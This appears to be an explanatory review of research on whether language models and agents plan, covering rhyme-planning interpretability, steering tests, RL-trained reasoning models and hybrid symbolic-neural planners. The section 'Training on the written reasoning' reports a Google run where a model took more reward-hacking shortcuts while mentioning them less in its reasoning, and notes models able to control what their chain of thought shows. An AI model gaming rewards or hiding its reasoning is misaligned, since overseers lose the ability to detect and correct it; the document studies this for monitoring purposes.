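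The 70% measures how often the intervention worked, not how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the imitation network lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan. Across all the subjects they studied, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts, and they published the successes. The experiment is strong evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme, but weak evidence about how often it does.

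The result only partly meets Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. The model represents a future word, and that word influences what it writes. But a single target word is a subgoal rather than a sequence of actions, and the experiment does not show that the model predicts how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out compared with one ending in "habit".

### Measuring planning in 23 models

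Outside researchers could not repeat this experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests and applied them to 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most came in both a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions.

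Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They test forward planning by steering, or adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at a single token. To steer from words like "wing" to words like "light", they take the average activations for first lines that end in "-ight" words, subtract the average for lines that end in "-ing" words, and add 1.5 times the difference.

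In one example, the first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering worked much less well in two of the base models that were worst at rhyming.

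The test for backward planning works as follows:

1. The model writes the second line of a couplet.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model fills in the missing word without knowing that it should rhyme.

For example, a model given a first line ending in "brick" wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still tends to supply "trick" when it sees only "And stood for years, enduring every", those words were leading up to the rhyme. All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines did to theirs.

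For most of the models, the steering results are weaker evidence than they look. Steering worked on the last word of the first line in all of them, but it also worked well on the line break in only a few. The activations for the last word have to encode how that word sounds. A model that improvises could use this information when it needs a rhyme, so changing the activations would change its rhyme too. A line break has no sound of its own, so rhyme information stored there is better evidence of preparation. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is also active on the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in a Llama model did not show this pattern on line breaks.

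For the other models, the test with the missing word is therefore the better evidence. It shows that the rhyme affects earlier words, but not that the model has already chosen its last word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer two models between "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 and 50 in the larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These models seem to prepare a sound more than a specific word, unlike Claude, which had specific words ready.

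In Gemma 2, the researchers also traced part of the mechanism to two attention heads that copy information from the end of the first line to the tokens of the second. In four couplets, changing only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly influence the output near the second line's end.

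### Articles, verbs and improvisation

Rhyming could be a special case, so Maar and colleagues also tested questions with one-word answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". If a model would normally answer "an eye", steering it towards "heart" should change "an" to "a" before the noun appears. Steering shifted the use of "a" and "an" in the expected direction in all 23 models. It was less successful at changing the noun, particularly when the question strongly suggested the original answer.

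A model might pick the right article or verb without having worked out the answer. Maar and colleagues tested this with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer begins "Now there", so the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. It could work out the number first and use it to choose the verb, or it could choose the verb from a separate cue and calculate the number afterwards, which Maar and colleagues call improvisation.

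They tested only Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and the results are mixed. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. This suggests that the verb can depend on something other than a planned number. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. In the question about the keys, the steered model answered "1" 58% of the time. It never did so when the researchers wrote "is" for it, so the steering must have changed more than the verb. They treat this as suggestive evidence of planning, which is reasonable for a test with ten questions.

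Planning was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues found signs of it even in models with 1 billion parameters, and they note that Hanna and Ameisen, in concurrent work, also found weaker planning in smaller models. But larger models also rhyme better, and the measures of planning rise with rhyming ability, so some of the increase may come from models learning to rhyme at all rather than from planning further ahead.

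### How far ahead do the plans reach?

In the couplet, Claude's plan specifies only the word that should end the line, "rabbit", which is the seventh word. The DRC agent plans much further ahead, and probes could predict its box moves 50 steps in advance. Its plan is also more detailed, with a direction for each square along the route. The agent has 1.29 million parameters, while the smallest language model that Maar and colleagues tested has more than 700 times as many.

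The comparison favors the agent in one respect, because its games involve no chance and its distant moves are already settled. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, and each pick changes what can sensibly follow, so a plan of the exact words 50 tokens ahead would be of little use. A long-range plan would have to concern something less specific, such as the topic of a paragraph or the answer to a question. The experiments on rhymes and articles didn't test for such plans, so they don't show how far ahead language models can plan.

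How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how much a model's activations reveal about later tokens before it starts to write. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the activations were informative mainly about the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths, they were also comparatively informative about tokens further along. Finding a path is much more like playing Sokoban than like writing ordinary prose, since a wrong first step can make the goal unreachable.

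The two kinds of plan also differ in how long an edit lasts. Taufeeque and colleagues forced their agent to follow a poor plan by editing its memory at every step. When they stopped, the agent usually found and followed a better plan. In Claude, one edit at the line break was enough to redirect the whole line. This is probably because the DRC agent keeps updating its map, while a transformer never recalculates the activations for a token it has already processed.

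### Translating activations into text

Each of these experiments began with a guess about what the model might be planning, such as a rhyme or an article. Newer methods instead translate activations into words. This is a form of plan extraction, although it can reveal many things besides plans.

*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using a collection of activations paired with questions and answers. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This version produces separate words, so a person still has to work out how they fit together.

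In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning then improves both copies based on how close the reconstruction is to the original. Anthropic explains that this indirect test is necessary because nobody can check a description directly without knowing what the activation encodes, and nobody knows that.

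The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without the tool.

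For plan extraction, the method has an advantage over a probe because nobody has to choose in advance what to look for. But it has the same problem as Sun and Sessions's search program, which could produce a plan from the values of an agent that had no plan. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so given an activation from the end of a poem's first line, it could infer that a rhyme is due and mention a rhyming word, whether or not the original model had chosen that word. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and it barely penalizes a false detail that hardly affects the reconstruction.

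A researcher could use the second copy to check a description. Suppose the description of the activation on the line break mentions "rabbit". The researcher could change that word to "green", have the second copy turn the edited text into an activation, and put that activation into the original model. If the line then ended in "green", the description would have captured something the model uses.

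Such tools matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model may solve a problem this way without a plan, but if it has one, nobody can find it by reading the output. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations.

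## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to write plans and follow them?

Sun and Sessions's agents learned from reward, and a separate search program then produced their plans. A reasoning model writes out its own steps, and reinforcement learning changes what it writes according to whether the final answer is right. Reward could therefore produce written plans directly, by making sentences that lead to correct answers more common.

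### Rewarding only the answer

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning from a base model, one that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part, but no advice on how to reason. A program rewarded each response for a correct answer and for using the markers. It compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran the model's code on test cases. It did not score the reasoning.

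Each token the model writes is an action, and the text so far is the state. But the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not learn Q-values. The model answers each question 16 times, and GRPO compares the responses with one another. If response i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

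Every token in a response shares the same advantage. If a correct response contains a plan that the model then ignored, the plan gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer. Over many responses, a useless sentence should gain nothing on average, because it will appear in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. Still, the model can get this reward without following the plan it wrote.

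### Longer reasoning and second thoughts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model's responses also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

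In one response, the model tried to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages like this. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment".

DeepSeek did not directly reward length or self-correction, so the model learned to write longer responses and correct itself because doing so helped it reach correct answers. But DeepSeek did affect length by doubling the maximum response to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

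R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning to train on. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### How much was already in the base model?

GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses to the same question. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one correct response in 16. At 0.01%, the chance is only 0.16%. Training can therefore make occasional successes more frequent, but it can hardly begin without them. The DRC agent started with almost random moves, whereas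 DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on many worked solutions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model also limits which problems the trained model can solve. It measures this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many.

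An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. The trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Training therefore raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

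The paper also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning they used after reinforcement learning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's responses could add new ones.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially if the answer is a small whole number. Second, a model that writes a good plan once in 200 attempts is of little use as a planner unless something can identify that plan. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit itself, at least for training in which the choice of problems changes as the model learns (a curriculum).

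### Which part of the reasoning improves?

A model can get more answers right by planning better or by making fewer mistakes in carrying out its plans. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. In these strategic phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", the model draws a conclusion, starts a new approach or returns to an earlier point. They treated all other text as execution.

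In the models studied, training typically had two overlapping phases. First, the models' predictions quickly became more certain for text that carries out steps, such as calculations. Later, the strategic phrases became more varied, and the responses became longer and more accurate. In some of the stronger models, the first phase was short or absent.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the failed responses by cause. Errors of planning and strategy fell more than other errors in every model shown, and in one Qwen base model the other errors did not fall. This supports the idea that planning improves most, although the evidence depends on GPT-4o picking a single cause for each failure.

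Wang and colleagues then changed GRPO to give strategic phrases extra credit. If a phrase would normally have advantage A, it receives

A + 0.2 |A|

This increases the reward for a correct response and reduces the penalty for a wrong one. The change raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 68.5% to 73.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 60.0% to 65.1% on the 2025 AIME. The model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 72.7% to 72.0%, and a Llama model gained little or nothing on several tests.

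The extra credit encourages strategic phrases even if they don't help. Suppose half the responses are correct, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 (this version of the method does not divide by the standard deviation). A phrase equally common in correct and incorrect responses would normally have an average advantage of zero. With the extra credit, it receives 0.6 and −0.4, an average of +0.1. A greater variety of such phrases after training is therefore weak evidence that they help, and the higher scores are better evidence.

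Many of the phrases also do not state a plan. "We can use the fact that," for example, does not describe a future action. The study shows that models get better at choosing how to approach a problem, but it does not show that they write a plan and then follow it.

### Learning when to plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied explicit plans that cover many actions. Their main test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. At each step, a language model reads a description of the agent's surroundings and chooses an action. The model can also write a plan, which stays in its input until it writes another.

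The researchers set out when a new plan is worth writing:

V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan) > cost

Here c is everything in the model's input apart from the plan, and V is the agent's expected future reward. The cost includes tokens, time, and the harm from changing plans too often. In the mug task, an agent that has just found the cupboard empty may gain a lot from a new plan, while an agent carrying the mug to the sink probably gains nothing. Training has to teach the agent roughly when to plan, because the agent does not calculate these values.

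The first agent tested, an untrained Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, did best when prompted to plan at fixed intervals of intermediate length, rather than at every step or never. In a second environment, where the agent explores a network it can only partly see, planning at every step led to the most backtracking. Telling the models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never.

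The researchers therefore trained a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The large model played 1,024 games, writing a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. The small model learned to imitate these games.
2. The small model played the game itself and learned from the reward, minus a charge for each token of a plan.

A second small model went through both stages without plans, imitating the same actions from examples whose plans the researchers had deleted. The model with plans learned faster in both stages and reached difficult achievements more consistently. It scored slightly higher than the large untrained model, 0.387 compared with 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

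Without the first stage, the model that could plan did worse than the one that could not. Reward alone failed to produce useful plans here, although it had produced useful reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two experiments differ too much in model, task and amount of training to isolate a cause, but a weaker base model may write good plans too rarely for training to reinforce them.

According to a language model that judged the games, the agent completed 20% of its plans after reinforcement learning, up from 16% after imitation alone, and replaced 41% for good reason, up from 35%. Dropping an outdated plan is often the right decision, but this agent's plans are poor forecasts of its full sequence of actions.

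When Paglieri and colleagues increased the penalty for each token, the agent wrote fewer plans but performed almost as well. They suggest that it had begun to plan internally. It may have, but training may instead have given the language model good habits, like the corridor agent's, for familiar situations. Probing or intervening on the model's activations could help distinguish the two explanations.

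The best evidence that the plans guide the agent comes from games in which a person wrote them. One plan was to go east, fight a skeleton and collect iron, and another was to enter a cave and seal the entrance with a stone. With a person's help, the agent collected diamonds and completed the game, which no agent had done alone. The model trained only to imitate games followed such plans less reliably. These are examples rather than a large controlled test, but they show that reinforcement learning made the agent better at following plans, even ones it had not written.

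### A planner and an agent that train each other

In *Learning When to Plan*, a single model writes the plans and carries them out. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperIgor, a system in which a language model turns an instruction into a list of steps and a separate neural network, the agent, learns to carry them out. The agent observes its surroundings and is given the current step, but never the instruction. It has to signal when it has finished the step.

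They tested it on CrafText, a version of Crafter with written instructions. To craft a furnace, for example, the agent first needs a wooden pickaxe and some stone. SuperIgor's training repeats four stages:

1. The language model, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, lists possible subtasks, guesses which ones depend on others, and writes up to 20 alternative plans for each instruction.
2. The agent learns by trial and error to carry out the plans. It receives a reward only when it has completed a whole plan.
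3. The researchers run the agent on each plan many times, with different random events, and record how often it succeeds.
4. The language model trains on pairs of plans for the same instruction, so that it comes to prefer the more successful one.

A reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little guidance, so it begins with single-step plans. Once it succeeds at a subtask often enough, it moves on to plans that combine such subtasks with at most one new one. With this curriculum and plans written by people, the agent mastered 14 subtasks in 10 billion steps of play. It mastered 5 without the curriculum, and 12 with the curriculum and the language model's plans.

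SuperIgor followed 34% of the simplest instructions after the first round and about 43% after the second, compared with 10% to 19% for agents that learned directly from the instructions. An agent trained on plans written by people followed 56% to 65%. An agent failed if it completed any of the game's listed achievements that the instruction did not include.

More practice for the agent could explain the improvement from one round to the next. To test this, Volovikova and colleagues compared three versions with the same amount of play:

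| Version | Instructions with several goals, seen in training | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not updated | 30% | 11% |
| Language model not updated, unsuccessful plans removed | 34% | 10% |
| Full SuperIgor | 36% | 17% |

Removing bad plans accounted for most of the improvement on familiar instructions. Updating the language model mattered more for new combinations, where the model could write plans that reflected what the agent had already done successfully. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and tripled the agent's training, the agent's success rate stayed at about 30%.

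Unlike Sun and Sessions's method, SuperIgor starts with a plan. The language model writes it, the policy learns to carry it out, and the results change which plans the language model prefers. However, later rounds mainly rank and filter the plans from the first round, so reward selects from what the language model could already write, as with DeepSeek's base model. The system therefore needs good plans to choose from. When Volovikova and colleagues left out the step that works out how subtasks depend on one another, the first-round success rate fell from 35% to 6%.

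### Does the written reasoning direct behaviour?

SuperIgor's agent has to rely on the plan because it has no other instructions. A reasoning model, however, still has the original question and can work out part of the answer in its activations, so its written reasoning may have little effect on its final answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the text and letting the model continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably did not depend on that text. The model relied heavily on its reasoning in some tasks and made little use of it in others. Larger models depended on the text less on most of the tasks.

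Researchers can insert a mistake into a model's plan to test whether the model follows it, but the result is harder to interpret if the model has learned to correct itself. Suppose someone changes "wash the mug" to "put the dirty mug on the desk", and the model continues with "wait, the mug has to be clean". The final result is the same as it was without the edit, but the model clearly responded to the edited plan. Researchers have to look at how the model recovers as well as at its answer.

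Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the steps a model writes need to make sense. They trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of an A* search, each of which a program could check, and then the path. Even models trained on correct searches sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path. The researchers then trained models on mazes paired with searches from different mazes. These models solved mazes about as well as the ones trained on correct searches, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

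Models trained to write the steps did better than models trained to give only the path, but not because the steps were a correct search of the maze in question. The text can therefore affect what a model does even if the model doesn't interpret it as a reader would.

The result is limited because the models were small and learned only to solve mazes, whereas a large language model has learned from human writing how sentences relate to what they describe. Paglieri and colleagues' agent followed plans that people wrote, which would be hard to explain if it ignored the plans' meaning. Useful plans are therefore sometimes accurate, but a plan's usefulness alone does not prove that it is accurate.

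### Training on the written reasoning

The model had nothing to gain from hiding its intentions under DeepSeek's original reward, because the program scored only the answer and the markers. Google has since studied what happens to a model's shortcuts when training also puts pressure on its reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

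Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

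In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, words related to hacking stayed about as common throughout. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. GRPO would produce this effect even if the model had no intention to deceive. Suppose two responses take the same shortcut, but only one mentions it in its reasoning. If mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward, the other response gets a higher reward, and its wording becomes more likely.

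The 61% measures how often certain words appeared, not how many shortcuts the model took. The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, so anyone reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But if the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

A model may also learn to control its reasoning without such pressure. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, is better than any other current model at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model that can leave something out of its written reasoning may not do so, but the ability makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

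Some models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

Editing a step in a written plan can show whether the model uses the plan, but it would not reveal a shortcut that the plan leaves out. In Google's run, the evidence of such shortcuts came from the solutions, so a reader of a written plan also has to examine what the model did.

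## Can planning be split between an implicit and an explicit component?

A reasoning model can't independently check a plan it wrote. Ron Sun proposes giving that job to a separate symbolic system. Language models would supply intuitions, and the symbolic system would question the models, check their answers and sometimes overrule them. Other researchers have built systems that divide planning in related ways and measured how well the division works.

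### Sun's two levels

Clarion, Sun's model of the mind, originally used three-layer neural networks for its lower, implicit level. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) concedes that networks this small cannot hold nearly as much intuition as a person has, and that Clarion cannot communicate in ordinary language. He therefore puts language models in the lower level, with a separately trained model for each kind of implicit process.

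In Sun's 2024 paper on combining the two, the symbolic level prompts the language models and checks, corrects or explains their answers. It also replaces those answers when necessary. Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug on the desk and the language model suggests carrying a dirty one straight there. A rule in the symbolic level could reject the suggestion, and the next prompt could include the reason. If the symbolic level already has the rule "wash a dirty mug at the sink", it could choose that action without the language model.

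Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, distinguishes two mental systems mainly by whether their representations are symbolic or distributed and whether their processing is precise or approximate. Popular accounts, such as Daniel Kahneman's, distinguish them by speed. Sun says that language models may one day be able to do all symbolic processing, but he would still keep a separate symbolic system, because people want to be able to follow, control and explain what a machine does. He also wants a system that can learn from a single case and change its behaviour without extensive retraining.

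### Prompts in place of activation

In the original Clarion, each concept in the symbolic level has links to many small features in the neural level. Sun uses "top-down activation" for a concept activating its features, and "bottom-up activation" for the features activating the concept. For example, "mug" might activate "has a handle" and "holds liquid". With language models in the lower level, a prompt replaces top-down activation, and the model's reply replaces bottom-up activation. Sun considered passing the model's internal vectors between the levels, but chose ordinary language because both levels can use it. He compares the exchange to a person's inner dialogue.

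Language is more flexible than the old links, but the symbolic level has to interpret it. A reply such as "it's probably in the kitchen" has to be turned into a rule or an action before the symbolic level can use it. Sun notes that language models can do this translation. If they do, the symbolic level depends on the implicit level to translate the implicit level's own replies, so the check could miss a mistake in translation.

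Sun illustrates the new version with an agent in an unfamiliar house that someone asks for a knife:

1. The symbolic level of the action subsystem looks for a rule that applies and finds none.
2. It prompts its language model for an action, and the model suggests thinking about the problem.
3. The request goes to the reasoning subsystem. Its symbolic level knows nothing about the house either, but its language model suggests trying the kitchen.
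4. The agent goes to the kitchen and repeats the process to work out where in the kitchen to look.

Once the agent has delivered the knife, reinforcement learning adjusts the language models, and Clarion extracts rules from them for later use.

Here the symbolic level passes requests along but contributes no knowledge about knives or kitchens. The useful idea comes from a language model. The agent also works out one step at a time, much as in ReAct, which Sun cites for this part of the design. Yet elsewhere in the paper he assigns explicit planning to unfamiliar situations like this one.

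He says little in his papers about how the symbolic level would make a longer plan. The 2024 paper mentions his work with Sessions but omits the details of planning for lack of space. The 2025 specification comes closer, letting the agent try whole sequences of actions in a mental simulation until one succeeds. But the neural networks that predict the results belong to the implicit level, so the plan would be only as reliable as their predictions.

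Checking is also weaker in the specification than in Sun's general description. To choose an action, Clarion picks one of the two levels at random, with probabilities that depend on how well each has performed, so a language model's action can go ahead without the symbolic level's approval. For reasoning, Clarion pools the results of both levels, and checking them with an inference engine is optional. Sun gives no measurements of how the new version performs.

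### Rules from a language network

Killian and Sun (2025) tested one part of the design in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*. They adapted Rule-Extraction-Refinement, Clarion's method for getting rules from a neural network, to text. Their lower level uses SBERT, a network that turns a text into 768 numbers but cannot generate text. A small classifier uses these numbers to predict whether an essay's author scores high on openness to experience, a personality trait. The data are 2,467 essays in which people wrote down whatever came to mind. Killian and Sun describe using SBERT as a first step before using large language models.

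For each training essay that the classifier gets right, the program hides one phrase of two to five words at a time and measures how much the error increases:

loss difference = loss(essay with the phrase hidden) − loss(original essay)

The phrases with the largest differences become rules. If a new essay contains a similar phrase, the rule counts for or against openness. The program then deletes rules that are right too rarely. In one version, it also tries broader rules by leaving out one of the words.

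| Example | Correct without rules | Correct with rules | Essays the rules apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 of 494 | 315 of 494 | 17% |
| 2 | 294 of 494 | 298 of 494 | 22% |
| 3, with broader rules | 154 of 247 | 156 of 247 | 47% |

These gains are too small to show that the rules improve accuracy. Even if the rules in the first example corrected four essays and spoiled none, a result that good would occur by chance one time in 16. Killian and Sun also chose examples in which the rules helped. They value the rules at least as much for explanation as for accuracy, since the rules show which phrases influenced a prediction. But the rules do not describe actions or their results, so the experiment does not test whether Clarion can extract a plan from a language model.

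### A small model that acts and a large one that plans

In *SwiftSage*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) divided the work between a small language model called Swift and a large one called Sage. They tested the combination in ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 kinds of school science task, such as boiling a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity. Each task is worth up to 100 points, with credit for intermediate steps.

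Swift has 770 million parameters and learned to imitate about 62,000 actions taken by a program written to solve these tasks. It chooses each action based on the last ten. Sage uses GPT-4 with two prompts. With the first, GPT-4 identifies which objects the task needs, which are still missing, what the subgoals are, which comes next, and whether any mistake needs fixing. With the second, it turns the next subgoal into a list of about five actions.

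Swift acts first. Control passes to Sage if:

- Swift has earned no points for five steps
- Swift proposes an action that the game does not allow
- Swift is about to make a critical choice, such as giving the final answer
- the game reports something unexpected, such as a broken stove

Swift takes over again when Sage's list is finished. The psychologist Jonathan Evans describes human thinking similarly: intuition produces a default response, which stands unless deliberation intervenes. Sun rejects this view as too simple, and in Clarion either level can guide the other.

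SwiftSage averaged 84.7 points, compared with 36.4 for ReAct and 45.3 for Reflexion, a method that lets the model reflect on a failed attempt and try again. All three used GPT-4. This comparison exaggerates the value of dividing the work between Swift and Sage, because Swift had trained on many solved tasks of the same kinds, while the other methods only had one or two examples in the prompt. Swift alone scored 49.2, which is a fairer baseline, so Sage added about 35 points. Lin and colleagues give no score for Sage alone, so their results don't show how much Swift added to the score. Swift did help save money, since SwiftSage used 757 tokens per action, compared with 1,971 for ReAct.

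The benefit also depends on the planner. The combination averaged 62.2 points when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, and on short tasks it scored 72.8, below the 78.7 that Swift scored alone. Handing control to a more deliberate component can therefore lower performance if its plans are worse. The switching rules also use the game's running score, and few real tasks provide one. Lin and colleagues suggest training a model to decide when to switch.

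### Searching only the hard part

In *System-1.x*, Saha, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained such a model by fine-tuning three versions of one 7-billion-parameter language model. The fast planner writes a plan directly. The slow planner writes out a search, including the dead ends, before giving its plan. The controller divides a problem into subgoals and assigns each to the fast or slow planner.

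A number x between 0 and 1 determines how much of the work goes to the slow planner. With x = 0.5, the easier half of the training problems go entirely to the fast planner. In the harder half, the slow planner gets half of each plan, in one continuous stretch from some state u to some state v. To choose the stretch, the training program minimises

h(start, u) − h(u, v) + h(v, goal)

where h estimates difficulty. In a maze, h is the number of obstacles in the rectangle between two squares. Suppose a path takes eight steps, and one possible four-step stretch has five obstacles in its rectangle, with one obstacle in the rectangle on either side. Its score is 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. Another stretch, with three obstacles and two on either side, scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The program therefore assigns the first stretch to the slow planner. The controller learns from many such examples and then has to divide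 new mazes without knowing the solution.

The mazes have 25 squares, 40% of them blocked. The table shows the share of valid plans and the average number of states that each planner explored.

| Planner | States explored | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 3 | 48.7% |
| Slow only, with search cut short | 13.6 | 37.2% |
| Both within one maze | 13.6 | 70.4% |
| One planner for each maze, chosen by the controller | 17.4 | 79.5% |
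| Slow only | 24.4 | 94% |

With search limited to 13.6 states, dividing the maze nearly doubles the slow planner's success rate. But Saha and colleagues imposed that limit by stopping searches early, and a search stopped before it reaches the goal usually produces no plan. When the limit is 24 states, searching the whole maze works better. Dividing a maze can also make plans longer, because the controller's subgoals may lie off the best route. Only 61.5% of the plans from the divided mazes were both valid and as short as possible.

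The controller makes useful choices. When the researchers assigned a random half of the mazes to the slow planner, the success rate was 70.5%, about the average of the two planners' separate rates. The trained controller reached 79.5%, nine percentage points higher.

In Blocksworld, the researchers trained the planners on plans of up to six steps and tested them on plans of seven to ten. The fast planner solved 9% of these problems. The slow planner solved 28% but explored 55 states on average. With a limit of 30 states, the combination of the two solved 25% and the slow planner alone solved 13%. Splitting a long problem probably helped because it gave the fast planner short pieces like those it had trained on.

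Saha and colleagues also replaced the slow planner with an ordinary A* program. In mazes, this combination found valid plans 70.5% of the time after exploring 11.6 states, compared with 31% for A* alone with the same limit. Without a limit, A* solves such mazes, and a computer can search 25 squares almost instantly. Exploring fewer states matters when a language model has to write out each one, but hardly matters when a program does the searching. The researchers acknowledge that counting states ignores this difference.

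### Leaving the search to a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the whole search to a classical planner. A person first writes a PDDL file describing the actions. GPT-4 then translates a problem from English into a second PDDL file. The planner finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

The tests of LLM+P covered 20 tasks in each of seven areas, including Blocksworld, mixing cocktails and changing tyres. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 alone wrote valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks. LLM+P solved 97. In Blocksworld, LLM+P raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, but neither method solved any of the tasks about painting floor tiles.

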